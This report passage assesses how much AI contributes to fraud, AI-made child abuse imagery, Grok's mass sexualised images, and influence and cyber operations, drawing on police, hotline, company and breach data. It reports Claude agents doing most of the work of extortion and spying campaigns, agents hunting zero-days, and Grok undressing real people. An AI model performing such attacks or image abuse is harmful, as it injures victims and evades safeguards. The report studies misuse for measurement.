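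News reports sometimes link a fraud total to AI without counting the cases that involved AI. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports more than 444,000 cases in a British fraud database in 2025, up 6 percent from the year before, but this total includes all kinds of fraud.

### Britain

The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, has a narrower count. Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the year to March 2026, up from 193 a year earlier. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was the most common type, usually with an AI-generated video of a public figure seeming to endorse a scheme. Some victims believed that criminals had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking checks.

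These sums are small compared with all reported fraud. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) implies annual losses of about £880 million from investment fraud alone. The £9.6 million covers every type of fraud over a slightly different period, yet equals about 1 percent of that amount. The corresponding share in the FBI's data is 7.3 percent. The gap more likely comes from how cases are counted than from British victims encountering much less AI, since the same groups target both countries. The British figure includes only cases in which the victim identified AI as a factor, while the FBI's includes any that refer to AI.

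The fivefold rise in reports could mean that scammers used more AI, or that more victims had heard of deepfakes and looked for signs of them. The National Assessment Centre (2026), a British government body that assesses serious crime, judges that the threat from fraud likely grew between 2023 and 2025, but its judgement covers all fraud, not only fraud involving AI.

Most victims don't report fraud, so police figures describe a minority of cases. Using a household survey, the ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimated 4.2 million incidents of fraud in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. Of the roughly 3 million that involved a loss, 70 percent cost the victim less than £250, and only 1 percent cost £10,000 or more. These small frauds rarely reach the police, and nobody knows how AI was used across them.

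### Hong Kong and the Arup case

The best-known AI fraud took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup received a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer in London and joined an encrypted video meeting with four to six apparent colleagues. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that the supposed officer spent most of the meeting giving instructions to transfer money to various accounts, then ended it in a hurry. The company lost HK$200 million, or about US$26 million.

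AI probably made a real difference here, because a hired actor couldn't have passed for several people whom the employee might recognise, and the video meeting made the request more credible than an email would have. But criminals had long obtained similar sums with emails alone. The tools may also have been fairly simple, since a meeting in which one person gives orders and then leaves needs little live interaction.

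The Arup case shows how much one fraud can affect the totals. Hong Kong police recorded about 44,500 deception cases in 2024, with losses of about HK$9.2 billion, according to figures in the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Arup's loss was more than 2 percent of that money. Lo (2024) reports that online fraud cases rose by less than 1 percent in the first five months of that year while losses rose by 37 percent, which a police source partly blamed on two deepfake scams. Arup's loss equals about a third of the increase in losses.

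The Hong Kong government counted only three frauds that involved deepfakes from January to November 2024. In the largest single fraud of the first nine months of 2025, fraudsters used a deepfake of someone the victim knew to divert HK$145 million in virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025). This was 2.6 percent of the period's fraud losses. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024) describes a smaller case, involving HK$200,000, in which a group used face-swapping software to apply for online loans with stolen identities.

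In *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, officials report no deepfake scams among the 11,565 technology crimes of January to May 2026, which cost HK$2.07 billion. Better deepfake generators were available by then than in 2024, so access to the technology evidently didn't limit these scams. Fraudsters still have to find an employee who can move millions, learn how the company works and hide the money, and a better deepfake doesn't reduce that work.

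However, a count of zero deepfakes doesn't rule out other uses of AI. TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026) cites police as saying that investment fraudsters usually use AI-generated advertisements and websites, and often persuade victims to invest in AI as well as cryptocurrency. Investment fraud caused losses of HK$1.66 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly half of all fraud losses. The share of all fraud losses that involved AI could therefore be close to zero or close to half, depending on whether an AI-generated website counts.

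## What hotlines and police report about fake sexual images

Most of the harm that fake sexual images do to the real people shown in them is not financial, so fraud statistics capture little of it. Long before AI, people could paste a face onto a naked body with photo-editing software, but each picture took time and some skill. Newer tools need only a photograph, so AI may have increased the volume of this kind of misuse more than that of any other kind.

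The most complete counts of fake sexual images come from two organizations and cover only images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assesses suspected child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US hotline to which American companies must report such material when they become aware of it.

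### AI-made material as a share of the total

IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that analysts confirmed 449,298 images as child sexual abuse in 2025 and judged 4,586 of them, or 1 percent, to be AI-generated. AI's share of videos was higher, at 5.4 percent. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* reports 8,029 AI images and videos in total. Subtracting the images leaves 3,443 AI videos, out of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

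The 2025 total of 8,029 was 14 percent higher than in 2024 because videos increased by more than still images fell. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) gives a 26,362 percent rise in AI videos, which implies that analysts found only 13 in 2024. Nearly all of that year's roughly 7,000 items must therefore have been still images, and their number fell by about a third in 2025. Over the same period, reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain a single picture or a large set showing the same child, so a few large sets can change the image count substantially.

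The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares this with 4,512 for all of 2025, slightly below the figure in IWF's annual data. At the first-half pace, 2026 would end with about 12,600 images, nearly three times the 2025 total but less than twice the 2024 total.

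NCMEC's numbers are much larger and harder to interpret. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. But Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1.1 million of these, almost three quarters, after detecting suspected abuse material in datasets for training AI. Those reports concern material the company found in its data rather than material made with AI, and they gave police no usable information about offenders or victims.

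An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page also gave 1.5 million for 2025. The current version gives "more than 400,000", compared with 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Growth since 2024 is about 22-fold using the earlier figure and about sixfold using the current one.

About half of the 400,000 reports don't contain enough information to show what part AI played. In 145,000 of the others, users applied AI to an abuse file without typing any instructions, and in 30,000 they uploaded a file and tried to generate new material from it. Only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made material. These three groups add up to 182,000 reports, or 0.9 percent of all reports in 2025.

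Some of the growth may reflect more thorough reporting. Reports of online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes, rose by 158 percent in 2025, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report it. Just over 300 companies sent any reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total, so a change in how one large company reports can look like a change in crime.

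Other errors make the AI share too low. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Staff can also miss fakes. IWF analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they saw more that resembled ordinary, badly lit photographs. Even if NCMEC's staff had found all 158,000 files in 2025, these would be 1.1 percent of the 14.6 million they labelled that year.

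| Count for 2025 | Linked to AI or faked | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF, confirmed images | 4,586 | 449,298 | 1.0% |
| IWF, confirmed videos | 3,443 | 63,682 | 5.4% |
| NCMEC, all reports | 1.5 million | 21.3 million | 7% |
| NCMEC, without Amazon's bulk reports | about 400,000 | 20.2 million | 2% |
| Report Remove, confirmed reports from children | 221 | 1,175 | 19% |
| FBI, extortion complaints | 1,764 | 89,129 | 2.0% |

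The highest share comes from Report Remove, a British helpline that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. In 221 of the 1,175 reports that analysts confirmed in 2025, the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). There were 268 such reports in the first half of 2026. A child who never posed for a picture is a good judge of whether it is real, but "fake" here includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

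Old images probably explain the gap between 1 percent and 19 percent. Real abuse images circulate for decades, so totals of this kind include a great deal of old material. NCMEC has received one child's images more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Children who contact a helpline mostly describe recent events, so their reports are a better guide to how often AI figures in new cases, although the sample is small and British.

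### Sextortion

Sextortion means threatening to publish someone's intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. It usually needs no AI. The criminal uses a fake account to pose as someone of the victim's age, persuades them to send an image and then makes demands. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. Among those that gave an age, just over half came from people under 30, and the largest group was aged 20 to 29.

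NCMEC received more than 80,000 sextortion reports in the same year. The two totals overlap because the FBI sent NCMEC more than 5,700 submissions involving minors. Reports of financial sextortion, which often targets teenage boys, averaged 137 a day, 37 percent more than in 2024. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who took their own lives after becoming victims.

The FBI doesn't report what share of sextortion complaints mentioned AI. Two percent of all extortion complaints did, as did 3 percent of complaints labeled "crimes against children". Mentions of AI are probably more reliable here than in investment fraud complaints, because people know when a nude picture of them can't be genuine. They would still miss an AI-generated face on the criminal's fake profile.

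AI can remove the hardest step in sextortion, which is getting the image. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send one and the offender made a fake to use as blackmail. So far, though, AI fakes and sextortion seem to affect different children. Girls appear in 97 percent of the AI images that IWF confirmed in 2025, while boys are the victims in 95 percent of the British cases in IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. If fakes had already replaced real images in most sextortion, IWF would probably have found many more boys in the AI images.

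### The tools

Much of this material comes from tools that no leading AI lab makes. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, and NCMEC is tracking cases across the United States of students using them against classmates. Experts and law enforcement officials told NBC News that offenders also use openly released models and ready-made websites. IWF found subscription services that let customers generate abuse images, some of them using the likenesses of known victims.

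Hotline reports give a poor picture of how these tools compare, because companies report what they see on their own servers. An offender who runs an open-weight model at home produces no report unless the images later turn up on a monitored platform, so hosted services are more visible than private software. Reports from hosted services can also be incomplete. NCMEC lists xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, among the companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked the information needed to establish where an offence took place, though NCMEC noted significant improvement in early 2026.

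### Grok at the turn of 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to undress or sexualise people in real photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

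The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center used AI to help classify the sample and counted 12,995 images as sexualised, from which it estimated a total of about 3 million out of 4.6 million. In the same sample, 101 images appeared to sexualise children, which gives an estimated total of about 23,000.

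A sample of that size gives the 65 percent to within a point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definitions matter more than sampling error. The center included men and children as well as women, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. It counted images regardless of whether the person was real or had consented, so Musk's picture of himself would count. The center is also an adversary of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over an earlier study and lost, with an appeal pending. But the newspaper's separate, narrower count is also well over a million.

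Later accounts have dropped some of these qualifications. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), whose summary is AI-written, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The center's category was broader than the legal one, so its 23,000 in eleven days can't be compared directly with IWF's 4,586 in a year.

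On 8 January X limited image generation by the public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it announced that nobody could ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing anymore. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

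Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X first put the responsibility on users, saying that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the inquiry in October.

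The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to limit risks such as the spread of illegal content. The EU's ban on undressing tools took effect in early December 2026, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it already had. Britain has made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce abuse material, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

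### Ordinary ability, wide distribution

Under this report's definitions, the episode was simple AI use rather than frontier-dependent misuse. Grok is a frontier product, but undressing apps could already do much the same thing. Imran Ahmed, who runs the center, made the same point to the New York Times and argued that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or place inside a large platform. Changes in the number of images support his view. The number rose 14-fold in nine days after Musk's posts and fell when X began charging for access, and both events affected who used the feature more than what it could do.

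Grok could still have added many images that would not otherwise have existed. Without it, users would have had to find an undressing app, the next-best tool, and post the results themselves. Nobody has measured how many would have done so. If nine in ten of the 1.8 million images would have existed anyway, Grok would still have added 180,000 in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because a forum video is usually more explicit and takes more work than an edited photograph, but the difference in scale still seems important.

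The availability of other generators may also matter less for fake sexual images than it did for fake news videos. People who made fake news videos for money or politics had a reason to look for another generator when OpenAI withdrew Sora, but many of Grok's users were following a trend on a site they already had open. Closing the public feature probably stopped some of them altogether, while others may have moved to the private app, where outsiders can't count the images.

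X changed the outcome within days by restricting access to one feature, which no company can do for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A comparison based only on model ability would put the X case in the same category as a teenager's undressing app, and could lead a laboratory to conclude that safeguards on its own products hardly matter for simple misuse. Comparisons therefore need to record how many people can reach a tool, and whether it publishes what they make, separately from how capable the model is. Incident counts don't do this either. The OECD's monitor, for example, lists the 3 million images as a single entry.

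## What AI companies report about misuse of their own models

Only xAI can count the sexual images people make in Grok's private app. Outsiders also cannot see much other misuse, such as a propagandist drafting an article with ChatGPT or a hacker planning a break-in with Claude. The companies can examine the accounts involved, and since early 2024 OpenAI and others have published descriptions of what they found. These reports are the best available evidence of how people misuse leading laboratories' products, but they give almost no indication of how often it happens.

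### How companies find misuse and choose what to publish

According to its *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic finds suspicious activity through automated detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then review the user's activity, try to identify the user, and ban the accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that on their own could be either abuse or ordinary work. Companies are therefore likely to miss people who misuse their models but ask only for this kind of help.

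AI companies also lose sight of an operation once it leaves their service. OpenAI notes in the February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that misusers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic linked a Russian organisation known as Politology to a Claude user who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In October OpenAI found signs of a connection between the same organisation and a ChatGPT campaign in Latin America, so each company may have seen only part of the organisation's activity.

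Google can see more than misuse of its own models, because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases as well as on misuse of Google's Gemini model, and a later edition covers tools made by other companies. Microsoft's security researchers also publish on attack methods. In July 2026 they described a way of stealing data from hotel guests, and Anthropic later reported that a Russian-speaking group had used both this method and Claude. Evidence from a victim's network rarely identifies which model helped an attacker, but Anthropic could make the link because it had records of the group's activity on Claude.

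Companies publish only some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents what Anthropic describes as its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. A larger study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. These are a subset of the bans, chosen because they had enough detail to classify.

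Even a complete list of bans wouldn't show what share of attacks and campaigns used AI. Calculating that share would also require counting those by people who used another company's model, a downloaded one or no AI at all, which no AI company can do. Companies select striking cases to publish, which probably makes the average misuse look more sophisticated than it is. They also have some interest in publishing such cases, which advertise both their vigilance and the power of their products.

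### Covert propaganda

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, of 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian and a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names at about a dozen outlets, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or midsize, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes one of the invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", whose opinion column on the war with Iran appeared in a small Florida newspaper.

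The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches to editors and draft internal reports, none of which required a new ability. A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, which one fluent writer could manage, and false bylines are much older than AI. The operators also generated batches of social media comments. AI's speed should help more with this task, but OpenAI found few likes, views or replies. The company said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

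The Russian campaign reached more people and relied even less on AI-written content. Its operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The staff wrote much of the published research themselves. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, but also used it for fake leaked documents and audio scripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). According to Antoniuk, officials had to deny some of the resulting rumours, and fact-checkers investigated them.

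OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first campaign it had disrupted at that level. Researchers use this six-category scale to measure how far a campaign spreads. Category 1 covers content that stays within one community on one platform.

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* notes that OpenAI's models hadn't written the articles on the institute's website. Some were years old, and others carried the wrong author's name, including one apparently copied from a Cambridge University Press original and credited to a Nottingham professor. The deception relied mainly on low-tech manipulation, and the accounts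 used ChatGPT to write social media posts that sent people to the site.

Anthropic reported that a French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, with more than 300 X accounts to promote them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement, and it rated the operation Category Two. The propagandist in the Central African Republic had an FM radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets to carry the material, and that operation reached Category Four. The contrast supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that distribution limits such campaigns more than the cost of producing content does.

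Anthropic often stops a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, which weakens the comparison. Some campaigns with little reach might have found an audience later, and campaigns that companies never detected may have reached more people.

### Cyberattacks

Polishing an English article doesn't take the newest model, but until recently AI models couldn't work through a stranger's computer network for hours, choosing each step based on the last. Cyberattacks are therefore the most likely kind of misuse to depend on frontier models.

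In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data within a month from 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands exceeded $500,000, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025). Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude chose which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms. The new element in this old crime was that one person could delegate almost all the work.

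The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 went further. The table sets both cases beside three from the company's September 2026 report.

| Case | What the model did | Organisations targeted | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal extortion, reported August 2025 | Nearly every stage, including setting ransoms | 17 | Data stolen and ransoms demanded |
| Chinese state-sponsored spying, reported November 2025 | 80 to 90 percent of the work | About 30 | A small number of successful break-ins |
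| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | Built attack tools, repaired them after detection, ran fake emails | More than 20 | Email taken from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Looked for unknown software flaws, scouted networks | About 50 | Break-ins at an education company and a retailer, citizen records from a government agency |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Scouted targets, wrote and tested attack code | 42 | Access to at least 14 |

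The numbers of targets aren't strictly comparable, because the Russian-speaking group's total includes organisations that appear only in its plans. Even so, the activist, working alone, got into a third of 42 political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and published personal data on people linked to a political movement.

In 2026, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a related theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic adds that a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

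Damage that an agent causes without a human misusing it counts as an accident, not misuse. One example is the AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails. The Chinese-speaking group's thirteen agents also gathered information on a schedule without supervision, but this was still misuse because people had set them up for that purpose.

### Which attacks needed new abilities

Most requests for help with hacking are less advanced than these cases. Guru and colleagues found that 67 percent of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 6.5 percent had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. People were writing malicious software long before language models, so the larger group mostly did familiar work faster. The smaller group had higher risk scores on average, and attacks that depended on models' recent abilities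 are more likely to be found there.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score rates how concerning an account was, based on the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded.

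Among the 2026 cases, the Chinese-speaking group is the strongest candidate for misuse that depended on a frontier model. Its agents searched security products and network equipment around the clock for zero-days, flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Finding such flaws normally takes scarce experts a long time. Google has also reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw, that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. The fully automated attack system that Google attributed to Russian-speaking hackers is another candidate.

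But Anthropic's own evidence complicates the classification, because all the cyber cases in its September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against hacking. The attacks that Anthropic caught therefore didn't need its strongest models, though one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

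It is harder to tell whether the attackers needed models as good as Opus. Anthropic measures a model's contribution by comparison with using no AI at all. Testing whether a frontier model was necessary would mean repeating parts of an attack with older or downloadable models, and the case studies don't include that comparison.

These abilities also spread quickly. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the spying campaign's methods in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, some of whom used publicly available attack software. Anthropic also states that none of the operations relied on an entirely novel technique. The activist did find a previously undocumented flaw in website software, but exploiting such flaws is an old method. According to the company, AI reduced the labour needed, since one operator could now handle dozens of victims at once.

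On this evidence, most recorded hacking with AI uses it in simple ways, but the scale of the largest operations probably depended on models that were near the frontier at the time. A skilled team could have attacked the same victims more slowly without AI. The activist had no team, so AI seems to have contributed more than speed in that case.

### What outsiders dispute

The November 2025 case drew the most doubt. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, notes that some researchers urged caution because the case had received little independent validation. Outsiders can't inspect the accounts, and Anthropic doesn't name most victims.

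The figure of 80 to 90 percent measures how much of the work the AI carried out. An automated scan that takes thousands of small steps can dominate such a measure even if the few human decisions mattered more. The people in that campaign chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude, using existing security-testing software. Guru and colleagues found that the attackers used 30 recognised hacking techniques, and that dozens of accounts rated medium risk used a comparable number. They attribute the campaign's danger to the way the attackers linked the steps together. This makes the people who built the system more important than the 80 to 90 percent figure suggests.

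It is also unclear how much skill AI replaces. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September report found that AI has removed the advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The case studies only partly support this. Anthropic's evidence on the Russian-speaking group is consistent with state espionage. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were computing undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The French-speaking activist is the best example of AI replacing skill, although someone who sets out to build a custom scanning tool may already have been a capable programmer.

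### How break-ins usually begin

Companies that investigate break-ins start from the victims, so their statistics, unlike those of the AI companies, include attacks with and without AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Among the breaches for which Verizon reports how attackers first got in, 31 percent began with a software flaw and 13 percent with the abuse of login details. The 13 percent figure understates the role of passwords, because login details were abused at some stage in 39 percent of breaches, according to Passwork, a maker of password software.

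Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, has a similar figure for software flaws. The table shows how attackers first got in, both for all break-ins where Mandiant could identify this and for break-ins to cloud services, which SecurityWeek reports separately.

| First step | All break-ins | Cloud break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
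| Deceiving someone by phone | 11% | 23% |
| Access that another group had already gained | 10% | Not listed |
| Stolen login details | 9% | 16% |
| Deceptive email | 6% | 15% |
| Malicious or bribed insider | 6% | 14% |
| Break-in at another company | 5% | 17% |

Deceptive calls and emails started 17 percent of the break-ins and 38 percent of those in the cloud. Much of this is low-tech manipulation. In one series of attacks, callers posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords. In another, during the first half of 2025, callers persuaded staff to approve a malicious application, and the companies later received extortion notes in the name of ShinyHunters. The suspected affiliates who used Claude in 2026 also made deceptive calls, so AI seems to have supplemented the older method rather than replaced it.

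Neither company's headline figures include the share of break-ins caused by AI. Mandiant found that attackers were increasingly using AI, especially in the early stages of attacks, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". It attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to human and systemic failures. AI was therefore probably necessary for only a small number of 2025 breaches, although it may have helped with many more.

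Verizon's report has more detail on AI, but Anthropic supplied some of the data, so it isn't an independent check on Anthropic. In its data, fewer than 2.5 percent of observations of AI-assisted malicious software involved less common techniques, and in the median case, 55 known programs already did the same thing. According to theCUBE Research, phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system.

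Email phishing's share of the break-ins Mandiant investigated fell from 22 percent in 2022 to 6 percent in 2025, although AI's help is easiest to get and most widespread for phishing. AI wrote about half of the spam in Barracuda's sample by April 2025, so any effect of AI on break-ins would be expected to appear in phishing. Mandiant refined its categories for 2025 to separate phone calls from email, which may account for some of the last drop. Email filters also improved, and attackers turned to other methods.

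The rise in attacks on software flaws is harder to interpret. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) credits AI with shortening attacks from months to hours. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the researchers blamed the rise more on organisations' failure to keep up with repairs. Their data support this explanation, as organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list of those under attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to fix them fully grew from 32 to 43 days.

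These statistics also end before the newest AI cases begin. Verizon's data stop in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, when the coverage in Anthropic's September report starts. Verizon warned that its assessment of AI might already be obsolete (CGTN, 2026). Later editions may not show AI's role either, because investigators will record a software exploit whether a person or an attacker's AI agents found the flaw and wrote the program that exploits it.

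## Whether better fakes deceive or persuade more in experiments

Breach statistics, fact-checkers' archives and complaint data record what happened, but they can't show what would have happened if the same person had used a cruder tool. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to see either a deepfake or the same falsehood as text or an edited clip, and then comparing what the groups believe. This is the most direct test of marginal contribution, although it measures only the effect on each person who sees the fake.

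### The same lie in different formats

In the autumn of 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary, as described in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. For some participants, the feed also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a text or a skit by an impersonator. The researchers had made the deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. Other participants saw a conventional attack ad or nothing false. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more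 than the attack ad did.

The same people then tried to identify the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21 percent recognised a fake video of Hillary Clinton discussing tax policy, while 89 percent recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. People were less likely to believe the more dramatic fakes, which limits how much damage a single video can do. Participants also rejected real footage that embarrassed their own side. Half of the Republicans believed a genuine leaked recording of Barack Obama, compared with 20 percent of the Democrats.

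These deepfakes are now old, and the experiment had no cheapfake. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) included one. In spring 2023, 802 Austrians each saw one of four versions of a Facebook post with a short clip of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview with an accurate caption. The other three saw a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Below it was either the unaltered interview, a version with sound cut in from other interviews, or a deepfake in which she said something close to the false claim. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed that she favoured Christian refugees and how much integrity she had.

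| Version | Agreement with the false claim | Rating of her integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Real clip, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real clip, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The cheapfake and the deepfake both increased belief in the claim compared with the accurate post, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Only the deepfake significantly lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity compared with the accurate post, but here too it did not differ significantly from the cheapfake. Yet participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four versions, by a third to nearly two thirds of a standard deviation. The deepfake was fairly simple, with a human imitator recording the voice and a phone app matching the lips to it.

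A video can evidently do harm without looking real. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Altered videos hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether video is more harmful than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested invented scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice on 2,085 people. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation, including people's willingness to vote for them, but text alone did not. According to Weikmann and colleagues, one possible reason for the difference from the Warren experiment is that Dan's politician was fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinions that could weaken a video's effect. In Dan's experiment too, cheapfakes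 did as much damage as deepfakes.

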